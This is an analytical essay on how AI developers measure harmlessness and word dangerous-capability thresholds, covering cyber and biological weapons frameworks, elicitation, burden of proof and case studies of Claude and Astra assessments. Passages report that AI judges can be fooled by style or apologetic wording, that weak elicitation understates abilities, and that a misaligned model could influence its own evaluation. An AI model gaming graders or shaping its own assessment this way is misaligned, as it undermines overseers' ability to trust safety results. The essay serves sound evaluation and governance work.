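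Developers can measure how an attacker's persistence affects a model's safety. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker adapts to the model's replies over several turns and gets *n* attempts. The model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, and OpenAI reports how the success rate changes as *n* grows. Reporting the rate this way is more informative than giving a single rate, at least for attackers similar to the ones OpenAI used.

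The same arithmetic applies within a conversation. A model with a 1% chance of a misstep at each of ten turns would behave appropriately throughout only about 90% of conversations. A model can therefore score lower on long conversations than on single requests without becoming more prone to missteps as a conversation goes on. Anthropic's reviewers did find signs of such a decline in Fable 5.1, which sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, but they found them by reading transcripts.

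### Whether the scores measure harmlessness

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues questioned the construct validity of many safety benchmarks. They gave each of several dozen models a general capability score based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely this score correlated with the models' results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was high for many benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness. A developer could therefore report progress on safety after only making a model more capable.

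The pattern did not hold for every test. For example, more capable models did worse on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. Anthropic's harmless response rate also does not appear to rise with capability, since Fable 5.1 was more capable than its predecessors on most tests but scored lower on the API. This makes it more credible that the rate measures something separate from capability, but does not show whether it is a good measure.

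*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a broader review, in which 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Most of the benchmarks' creators defined what they meant to measure, but about half of those definitions were contested, and only 16% of the studies used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Anthropic does better by printing a margin of error beside nearly every single-request score, but this margin covers only chance variation in the results. Fable 5.1's margin on the API is 0.73 points, while its scores on the API and claude.ai differ by almost five points.

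Experiments on graders give more direct evidence, because they hold the content fixed. Developers increasingly use AI models to judge responses, as there are too many for people to read. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) altered the style of responses and found that the share of harmful ones a judge missed rose by as much as 24 percentage points on the same dataset. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 AI judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift a judge's preference between two responses by up to 98%. A model could therefore score better by apologising while giving the same help. Anthropic's conservative grading offers some protection, since it flagged answers for their practical detail even when they discouraged drug use.

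*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates, the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that work, are unsound. Some researchers count an attack as successful if any one of many attempts works, and then compare it with an attack that got a single attempt. Others compare attacks that were tested on different harmful requests, or scored by graders that make different kinds of error. The resulting rates measure different things, even though they have the same name and unit. The same criticism applies to ranking companies by the percentages in their system cards.

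### Why developers keep separate policies

Developers have good reasons to define harm differently. One is that they serve different users. Claude.ai admits only adults, whereas OpenAI also serves teenagers and sets stricter limits for them on subjects such as eating disorders, sexual content and emotional reliance on the model. An answer about extreme dieting might be acceptable for an adult and harmful for a fourteen-year-old. Anthropic gives vetted biologists a version of its model with fewer restrictions, because information that would be risky to give a stranger may be part of their work. A single policy for everyone would either frustrate researchers or endanger teenagers. Laws also differ between countries. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in Germany but legal in the United States. Askell and colleagues wrote in 2021 that harm depends on the user, the time and the place.

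The argument justifies different rules, but it does not explain why the results are so hard to compare. A company can keep its own policy and still report absolute rates, state how many attempts each request received, and rerun old models whenever it changes a test. Anthropic's tables show several generations of Claude on the current version of its test, including that Fable 5.1 did worse on the API than the models before it. But those tables contain only Claude models, and OpenAI likewise compares Astra with its own predecessors. Either company could run the other's publicly available models on its own test. The results would favour whichever company wrote the policy, but outsiders could compare two developers' models on the same requests.

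## How dangerous capability is worded in different frameworks

Two companies could agree on a model's test results and still disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold, because they word their thresholds differently. A full threshold for misuse has five parts: an actor who gets help from the model, a task, an amount of help, a baseline to compare that help against, and a level of harm that could follow. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each specify some of these parts and leave others open.

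The wording below comes from Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which replaced the version that METR surveyed.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI each set a lower threshold for known weapons and an upper threshold mainly for novel ones. Google DeepMind instead separates its two levels by the amount of harm, and it also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

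| Threshold | Actor | Task | Amount of help | Baseline | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | "Significantly help" | None stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Design and deploy a new agent, from start to finish | Takes the place of a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
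| OpenAI, High | A "novice" with a basic relevant background | Create a known threat | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables the task | Tools available in 2021 | Not in the threshold; the framework as a whole concerns thousands of deaths or grave injuries |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a novel threat, or produce a regulated or novel one without human help | Enables the expert, or does all the work | None stated | For the expert's threat, comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous US category |
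| Google DeepMind, tracked level | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Unnamed "reference scenarios" | "Uplift" | A world without generative AI | "Significant but not severe" |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Unnamed "reference scenarios" | "Uplift" | A world without generative AI | "Severe scale" |

The lower thresholds look similar but differ in who counts as an actor. Anthropic's example is a person with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so a civil engineer would qualify. OpenAI specifies a "relevant" background, which might exclude the civil engineer. Google DeepMind describes actors by their resources, not their training. A microbiologist working alone with little money has few resources but is not a novice, so a model that helped only such people could count towards Google DeepMind's threshold and not towards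 OpenAI's High.

The frameworks also cover different tasks. OpenAI's High level covers creating a weapon, while Anthropic's lower threshold covers creating or obtaining one and deploying it. If that "and" is read strictly, a model that only helped novices produce a weapon could reach High but stay below Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI would rate a model Critical if it could run laboratory equipment and produce a regulated biological agent without human help, even if the agent was not new. Anthropic reserves its upper threshold for novel weapons, so that ability alone would put the model only in the lower category.

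OpenAI's wording seems to require more help than Anthropic's, since the assistance must be meaningful and also enable the novice to succeed. In the invented trial described earlier, 28% of novices succeeded without the model and 40% with it. One assessor could say that the model enabled the extra 12 people in every hundred, while another could say that it enabled nobody, because novices could already do the task.

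The frameworks use similar words for different levels of harm. A weapon able to kill 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. It would fall far below Anthropic's upper threshold, which uses COVID-19 as a comparison, because COVID-19 killed millions. Whether it would meet Anthropic's lower threshold depends on what "catastrophic" means. Anthropic's examples are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and 5,000 deaths in one attack might or might not cause such destabilization.

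Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework added a tracked level, which covers attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, counted the new level among the main improvements, but noted that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement.

Meta and xAI use different kinds of criteria from these three. Under Meta's "uniquely enable" wording, a model's help is all or nothing. xAI's 2025 limit on dishonesty applies to a model's behavior rather than its abilities, so a developer could meet such a limit by training the model to behave better without changing what it can do.

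### Cyberattacks

For cyberattacks, the three companies no longer share even an outline. OpenAI has two levels, Google DeepMind has one and Anthropic has none.

| Threshold | Actor | Task | Amount of help | Baseline | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | None stated | Whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or finding and exploiting useful flaws | Automates the work and removes "existing bottlenecks" | Undated | Not in the threshold |
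| OpenAI, Critical | None needed for exploits; otherwise someone who supplies a goal | Exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems", or novel attacks on hardened targets | Does all the work | None stated | Not in the threshold |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | None stated | "High impact cyber attacks" | "Sufficient uplift" | A world without generative AI | "Severe scale" |

The exploits in OpenAI's Critical level are zero-days, which use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. OpenAI gives a baseline year for biology but not for cyberattack. "Existing bottlenecks" presumably means those of April 2025, when OpenAI published the text, but a reader in late 2026 could think it means the bottlenecks at the time of reading.

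OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, published in December 2025, words the High level differently from the framework. It describes High as the ability to develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The first criterion is more demanding than the framework, which requires only that the flaws be operationally relevant. The second is less demanding, because a model can assist with an intrusion without automating it, and the framework requires automation. A model that could help a human crew but do little alone would meet the December description and perhaps not the framework's.

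Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's score on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High.

A third version appeared in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, where the level corresponding to High covers "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". This wording specifies who is helped and how much, which the Preparedness Framework does not. It could also narrow the threshold, since a model that mainly helped large state agencies might reach High without reaching the new level. OpenAI calls these levels "measurable thresholds", but the descriptions of the cyber levels contain no figures.

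OpenAI described the Critical level differently when it rated Astra Critical. Its framework requires the model to develop exploits "without human intervention". In September, OpenAI described a model that could do so "without a person guiding each step", and mentioned "well-protected" systems without saying that they had to be critical. The company may only have been simplifying for a general audience, but the simpler version is easier to meet.

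Anthropic once planned to have a cyber threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes its May 2025 policy, which described the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" but said that the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". Anthropic dropped the category in its February 2026 rewrite without defining the threshold, and had not restored it by July. The policy lists only the minimum risk areas that the company's risk reports must cover, so Anthropic can still assess cyberattacks in them, but the policy doesn't state the level of cyber capability at which the company must act.

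### Thresholds on ability and thresholds on harm

OpenAI's cyber thresholds concern what a model can do. Google DeepMind's concerns the extra harm to expect because people have the model. As *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out, the same ability can satisfy OpenAI's High level before it triggers Google DeepMind's threshold. The paper's formula for expected harm shows why. For any one kind of attack:

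expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability of success × average damage per success

The extra harm from a model is the total with the model minus the total without it, added up over every kind of attack.

A hypothetical model can carry out an entire break-in to a reasonably well-defended company network. Before its release, criminals make 1,000 such attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. With the model, they make 1,500 attempts and 10% succeed, which raises the expected harm to $300 million. If "severe" meant $1 billion of harm a year, the extra $200 million would be well below the threshold. The model would still qualify as High because it automates a whole operation against a hardened target.

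A model can also cross only the harm threshold. Suppose another model automates nothing and can do nothing that would impress a security expert, but gives criminals a little help with a very common fraud. If they make a million attempts a year, the model raises their success rate from 5% to 6%, and each success costs the victim $200,000, the extra harm is $2 billion a year.

Google DeepMind calls its threshold a capability level, but derives it by working back from a severe outcome to the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it. The company judges whether a model has reached that level as if the model had no safeguards. Limiting a model to a few trusted customers therefore does not keep it below the threshold, although Google DeepMind may take the limit into account when it later decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

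In the phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale", "severe scale" could describe either the expected harm or the attack itself. Suppose a model doubles the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people, from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. The extra expected harm is ten deaths a year, which would hardly qualify as severe, but the model has crossed the threshold if "severe scale" describes the attack. The tracked level refers to attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm", which favours the second meaning. Under that meaning, however, even a tiny increase in the chance of a huge attack might count, because the threshold gives no minimum.

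A developer can test for an ability more directly than it can estimate harm, which also depends on how many people would attack, how well defenders would respond and how much damage each attack would do. Even current losses are uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, which the paper treats as a lower bound. If a model raised losses by 1%, the extra harm would be $5 billion on the first figure and $166 million on the second, so only the first would exceed the hypothetical $1 billion threshold. For biological weapons, the paper found too little evidence to support any number.

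Thresholds on ability have the opposite weakness, because they can stop matching the harm that justified them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers harm from a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion. That dollar figure is less than a hundredth of the one for severe harm in the company's *Preparedness Framework*, yet the upper two levels for biological and chemical weapons are worded nearly identically in both documents. If a company with a threshold on harm lowered its definition of severe harm that far, some models that had been below the threshold would be above it.

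### The choice of baseline

OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has "unlimited access" to the tools of 2021, before the public had ChatGPT. Google DeepMind compares the world as it is with a world that lacks generative AI. These baselines are close but not equivalent, because laboratory equipment, published research and ordinary software have all changed since 2021. OpenAI's baseline excludes those changes, so OpenAI could credit a model with improvements that had nothing to do with AI, whereas Google DeepMind's baseline removes only generative AI.

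Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is more generous to a new model, since the comparison team may use the best AI models of 2023.

Suppose the developer repeats the earlier trial with thousands of novices, so that chance no longer matters, and 40% again succeed with the new model. The developer also tests several comparison groups and treats an increase of ten percentage points as crossing the threshold. All the figures are invented.

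| What the comparison group may use | Success rate | Increase with the new model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 24% | 16 points | Crossed |
| Today's tools, without generative AI | 28% | 12 points | Crossed |
| The best AI models of 2023 | 33% | 7 points | Not crossed |
| Last year's model | 38% | 2 points | Not crossed |

Comparing a model with an old baseline shows how much AI as a whole has added to the danger, while comparing it with a recent one shows how much that model adds. A company deciding whether to release a model has some reason to care about the second figure, because withholding the model would not remove the tools people already have. But the increases accumulate. If each of ten successive models raised the success rate by two percentage points, none would cross a ten-point threshold when compared with its predecessor, even though together they would raise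 the rate by 20 points.

An old baseline has practical drawbacks. Once a model crosses a threshold set against 2021, its successors will normally cross it too, so the developer needs a higher level to tell them apart. The conditions of 2021 are also difficult to recreate in a study, because today's search engines mix AI-written answers with their ordinary results. OpenAI itself does not use the baseline consistently. The *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats it for the middle biological and chemical level, but the example given for that level is information that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the "open internet" or in manuals, with no year attached.

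Google DeepMind leaves other companies' AI models out of the comparison that defines its threshold. But when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether another company's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards. A model could therefore cross the threshold because of what it adds compared with a world without generative AI, but still be released because it adds little to what public models can already do.

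### When many models met a threshold

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for advanced weapons development, covering models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". In its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met its upper biological threshold if one read it literally. It argued that this reading missed the intent, and said it would probably revise the wording.

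A criterion that refers to helping capable people can easily cover more than intended. Any good chatbot can give a well-funded team of scientists considerable help, if only by saving them weeks of reading, without giving them an ability they could not otherwise obtain.

On 26 May, Anthropic published a revised threshold for novel weapons, "to better track the threat model of concern". A model now crosses it if it replaces "scarce human expertise", so that a team could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Notes to the text include much of the detail missing from the threshold for known weapons. The team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes, and there might be hundreds of such specialists. The notes also include a 2023 baseline and a comparison with COVID-19.

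Anthropic's revised threshold is an improvement in that it includes details outsiders can hold the company to. It is harder to say whether Anthropic was right to revise it. The company reworded the threshold within weeks of conceding that many models met it on a literal reading. It may have been correcting a drafting error, or changing the threshold so that its models would not meet it. In Anthropic's favour, it disclosed the problem itself before changing the text, but outsiders had to rely on the company's own account of what it had originally meant.

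Anthropic also had less to gain from the change than it would have had under its earlier policies, because finding that a model had crossed the upper threshold would have been embarrassing but would not have forced the company to stop. If a model crosses that threshold today, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model. It recommends much more for the whole industry, including security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, but it does not commit to following those recommendations on its own.

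### Two models and a simulated attack

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 2 of 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cyberattack capability. Mythos Preview met no formal cyber threshold because Anthropic's policy did not have one.

The runs do not firmly establish that Mythos Preview was the better attacker, because two equally capable models would show a gap at least this wide, in either direction, in about one comparison in six. But the runs give no reason to think Mythos Preview was less dangerous than the other model. A reader who compared only the formal verdicts would have seen that one model was rated High and the other was not rated.

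The simulation cannot settle whether Mythos Preview would meet OpenAI's threshold either. Completing an attack from start to finish resembles "automating end-to-end cyber operations", but assessors would still have to agree that the simulated network was "reasonably hardened" and that 6 successes in 10 were enough. To apply Google DeepMind's threshold, they would also have to infer extra harm in the world from success in a simulation. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses a similar test, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and cautions that the results are not a direct estimate of success in real cybercrime.

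Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to its partners in defensive security, even though the model had no rating. OpenAI's framework allows a company to release a model rated High once it has adequate safeguards, so Mythos Preview faced a tighter limit than a High rating alone would have required.

This is good evidence that a developer can be careful without a threshold, but weaker evidence that it does not need one. OpenAI's High rating requires it to have safeguards against misuse before it releases a model, and critics can accuse it of breaking its word if it does not. Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking any cyber threshold in its policy. Its partners and the public had to rely on the company's judgement at the time, and Anthropic had not said in advance how capable the next model would have to be to be treated the same way.

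### The case for broad wording

Developers can defend broad wording by arguing that a threshold's purpose matters more than its literal text, since any text fixed in advance will fit some unforeseen cases badly. Anthropic acted on what it took to be the purpose of its policy in two such cases. Read literally, its upper biological threshold covered models that the company considered far less dangerous than the ones it had in mind, and it treated Opus 4.7 with less caution than the text required. The policy had no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview, a very capable model, fell outside the formal thresholds altogether, and Anthropic treated it with more caution than the text required.

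Anthropic had faced a smaller version of the problem before. Its 2023 policy specified placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously. The company later replaced them with tests it thought were better, then noticed that, on one interpretation, the policy had required an amendment before the change. Its review of the policy's first year concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. If the new tests were better, holding the company to the old ones would have made the assessment worse.

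Interpreting a threshold by its purpose requires someone to say what that purpose is. A company that interprets its own intentions after seeing the results has far more leeway than one bound by its text, even if it acts in good faith. It could reduce that leeway by writing down the purpose beside the threshold, with examples of models that should and should not cross it. If it revises the threshold, it could also apply the old wording until the new wording is in force, and accept an occasional false alarm.

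The other defence is that detailed criteria for weapons can themselves be hazardous. A would-be attacker could learn from a complete list of the agents, steps and skills that a developer tests for which ones matter most. The problem is clearest for nuclear weapons, where OpenAI notes that much of the necessary information is classified and that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. Anthropic reserves the right to remove material from its public risk reports if people could use it to cause harm.

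This is a strong argument for keeping part of the task secret, but not the rest of the threshold. Nobody gets closer to building a weapon by learning that a developer defines a novice as someone with a science degree, compares its models with the tools of 2021, or regards a ten-point increase in success as significant. Anthropic's May revision described the team, the baseline and the scale of harm in some detail without revealing anything useful to a weapon-maker.

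## What counts as evidence that a threshold has or has not been crossed

A threshold could specify the actor, the task, the baseline and the amount of help, and still leave open how sure a developer must be before it acts. One developer might act only once its tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, while another might act unless its tests show that the model has not. Because these rules place the burden of proof differently, the same results can lead to opposite decisions.

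### Ten failures in ten runs

Suppose a framework calls a model dangerous if it completes a simulated cyberattack in at least 20% of attempts. The developer runs the simulation ten times, and the model fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the developer can therefore rule out only success rates above about 26%, so the model may still meet the 20% threshold.

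The ranges in this table use a one-sided 95% bound at each end.

| Result | Compatible success rates | If the developer acts only when crossing is shown | If the developer acts unless crossing is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Up to 26% | No action | Action |
| 4 of 10 | 15% to 70% | No action | Action |
| 5 of 10 | 22% to 78% | Action | Action |
| 0 of 14 | Up to 19% | No action | No action |

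With ten runs, the two rules give different answers for any result from zero to four successes. The model would have to fail about 300 times in a row to bring the upper bound down to 1%, which is a lot of testing when a run can take most of a day. Even 300 failures would reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. They would still be weak evidence if the developer had given the model poor tools, or if the simulation was harder than the real networks it stood in for.

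The better rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If *q* is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, leaving out safeguards has an expected loss of *q* times the harm they would have prevented, and adding them has an expected loss of (1 − *q*) times the burden of needless safeguards. If the harm is 20 times the burden, the developer should add the safeguards whenever *q* exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. For a catastrophe the ratio could be far higher, which is a good reason to make developers rule a threshold out. But nobody can prove a capable model harmless, so a developer that demanded near certainty would put every new model under its heaviest safeguards. Somebody has to decide how much doubt is tolerable, and when Anthropic and OpenAI have announced that they "cannot rule out" a threshold, they have not said how likely they thought it was that the model had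 crossed it.

### Getting a model to do its best

A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model to show its full ability, because otherwise the model looks safer than it is. This work, called elicitation, includes giving the model suitable tools, enough time, several attempts and a good scaffold (the software that organizes its work on a long task).

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, collected examples in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic obtained a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had already obtained 0.51 from the previous model. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. After Meta ruled out dangerous cyber abilities in one of its models, other researchers repeated its tests with better elicitation and raised the result on one set from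 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman calls his examples cherry-picked, so they are evidence of how much a test can understate a model's abilities but not of how often this happens. He also thought Meta's model did lack dangerous cyber abilities, although Meta's tests had not established this.

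Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, allow a cleaner comparison because one company gave one model the same task with two scaffolds. The task was to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a 200-fold speed-up represented about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speed-up about 40 hours. The model's best result was 190-fold with the standard scaffold, just short of the 8-hour mark, and 427-fold with an experimental one, above the 40-hour mark. Anthropic published both figures, but a developer that tried only its standard scaffold would have underestimated what the model could do.

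To reduce the risk of underestimating its models, Anthropic tests versions from several points in training, including some without safety training, and combines the highest scores that any of them achieved.

### Cut-offs and saturated tests

A developer that fixes a cut-off before testing cannot pick one to suit the result, but it still needs to know what the score means. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote a test of creative biology, and people with doctorates in the field scored 14% on a sample of its questions. Opus 4.6 scored 60% on the test. Anthropic was willing to treat a low score as reassuring but did not know how high a score should cause concern. It also feared that small gains from model to model could hide the crossing of a threshold. It decided not to use the test as strong evidence for ruling out its upper weapons threshold.

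Results on different tests can also conflict. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 difficult software problems, just below the 22.5 that Anthropic had set as a sign of competence at ordinary engineering tasks. Yet it exceeded the cut-offs on most of the company's harder tests of AI research.

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. This is a particular problem for tests meant to rule out danger, because a high score on such a test is little evidence that a model has or has not crossed the threshold. The developer can then presume that the model has crossed it, build a harder test, or turn to softer evidence such as expert opinion. If the developer must show that the threshold has not been crossed, it should presume a crossing until it has better evidence.

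A developer can also keep using a test after finding that it no longer rules out danger. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic described its version of a biology test called LAB-Bench as saturated and no longer valid for that purpose. Stein-Perlman pointed out that Anthropic's assessment of the next generation did not mention this and simply reported that the models were below the cut-off. He allowed that some such unexplained choices might be justified, but outsiders could not tell which.

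### Claude Opus 4 and the use of precaution

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, without having determined that the model had crossed the lower weapons threshold, which would require them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reported that Opus 4 had clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tests, and that some of the outside partners who probed it found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Neither finding showed that the model had crossed the threshold, but together they kept Anthropic from ruling it out. The company said it was still investigating and might return to its ordinary safeguards if they proved sufficient.

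After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to apply the stricter safeguards to its next leading model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary, partly to practice running them. The episode is therefore good evidence that the company was willing to act under uncertainty, but weaker evidence that its test results drove the decision.

Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, alongside Opus 4 and kept it under ordinary safeguards because the company had concluded that it remained below the threshold. Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic had not explained how it reached this conclusion. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a model can be less capable than a dangerous one and still be dangerous.

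Stein-Perlman argued that readers could not get from OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's published scores to their safety verdicts, even where the verdicts might be right. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats. Its model o3 nearly saturated one of four biology tests and matched or beat the expert baseline on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these results fell short of its High capability threshold, or what results would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind judged Gemini 2.5 Pro safe in the same area and published scores from six multiple-choice tests, without comparing them to human performance. Stein-Perlman thought companies could easily explain how they interpret their results, whereas better elicitation and real accountability would be harder.

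No company appears to have answered him publicly, but some of his readers did. One defended very high cut-offs, arguing that current tests require neither long-term memory nor learning on the job, so a model can match an expert on a test yet be far less useful than that expert in practice. The same reader could not see why Anthropic would then treat Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently, and agreed that the company should explain. Another reported that Sonnet 4 could already find unknown software flaws, and blamed poor elicitation for the weaker published results. The first reply is a reasonable defence of a high cut-off, but it does not justify leaving the cut-off unstated. In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared recent model reports with a reporting standard called STREAM and still recommended greater transparency.

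Stein-Perlman also doubted that test results had much effect on what companies do. Anthropic had chosen Opus 4's safeguards early, so that case is weak evidence against his view.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

Anthropic was more open about the basis for its verdict on Opus 4.6, but it had fewer informative tests. It had to decide whether the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic reported that the model had saturated most of its automated tests for this threshold, so they "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out that the model had crossed it. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff.

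The survey asked whether the model could, with three months of improvements to its scaffold and tools, replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Some of those five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that 0 of 16 believed the model could be made into a replacement.

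METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in this survey evidence. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, the survey would have produced a unanimous and very misleading no. The survey's title and headings suggested that its purpose was to rule the threshold out, and Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign that the company had pressed them hard, but had received only summaries of the exchanges. One of the five never directly answered the question again, so the accurate result was 15 noes and one unclear answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1%.

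Anthropic had not set a cut-off for the survey in advance. It expected a model over the threshold to receive "many affirmative responses", and it is unclear whether five out of 16 counts as many. A developer that requires proof that the threshold has been crossed could reasonably say that most of the surveyed staff disagreed. But if it has to show that the model is still below the threshold, it would find it harder to dismiss five informed colleagues, two of whom thought the model had already crossed it.

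METR agreed with Anthropic's risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research by Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied heavily on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a scientific field. METR would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. The months of public use were good evidence by the time of METR's review, but Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model.

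In his post *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was now "relying on vibes" and that its system for deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold had broken down. He still thought Anthropic was right to release the model, and he considered every other company's system worse.

The verdict on automated research had less practical effect than the criticism might suggest. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed security measures it already had and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing aims of its own. The company had promised to write such a case anyway, to avoid depending on "difficult and subjective" judgements of ability. There it rated the risk of sabotage by the model "very low but not negligible".

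The company had no such fallback for its upper weapons threshold. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to exceed the lower cut-offs on all six tasks in a computational biology set. Anthropic based its verdict largely on a trial in which experts worked with the model. The model was slightly less helpful to them than its predecessor and still made errors serious enough to ruin the resulting protocols. More than a dozen specialists who separately examined the model found that it sped up research but did not consistently produce new ideas. This is better evidence than the staff survey because it comes from watching people use the model on relevant work. Even so, Anthropic admitted to "a substantial degree of uncertainty" about ruling the threshold out.

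Anthropic added safeguards in May 2025 because of uncertainty about the lower weapons threshold, but uncertainty about the upper threshold did not lead it to do the same in February 2026. The uncertainty may have been smaller the second time, and the next level of safeguards would have been more demanding, but Anthropic did not say how much uncertainty would have been enough for it to add them.

Anthropic disclosed that its staff, working under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for testing it. The company did not think this had significantly affected the results, but the practice would have given a misaligned model an opportunity to influence its own assessment.

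### Astra

OpenAI's assessment of Astra moved from one burden of proof to the other in less than four weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Its latest internal tests were only a few days old, and it published no scores. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said the company had told the administration it planned to delay the release. Astra is a much better counterexample to Stein-Perlman's doubt than Opus 4, since new test results led to costly action almost at once.

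By 1 September, OpenAI was ready to say that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. That score was weak evidence, because the model might have encountered the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in one component of a web browser. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered two unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and made working attacks from them.

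These results come close to the wording of the threshold, but OpenAI did not say how many critical systems Astra had defeated or how many would have been enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the rating on 3 September, when the company released the model.

An outside test gave some support to doubts that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reported that Astra's success rate on the company's hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. If Critical were defined by Irregular's Elite category, Astra would not have reached it.

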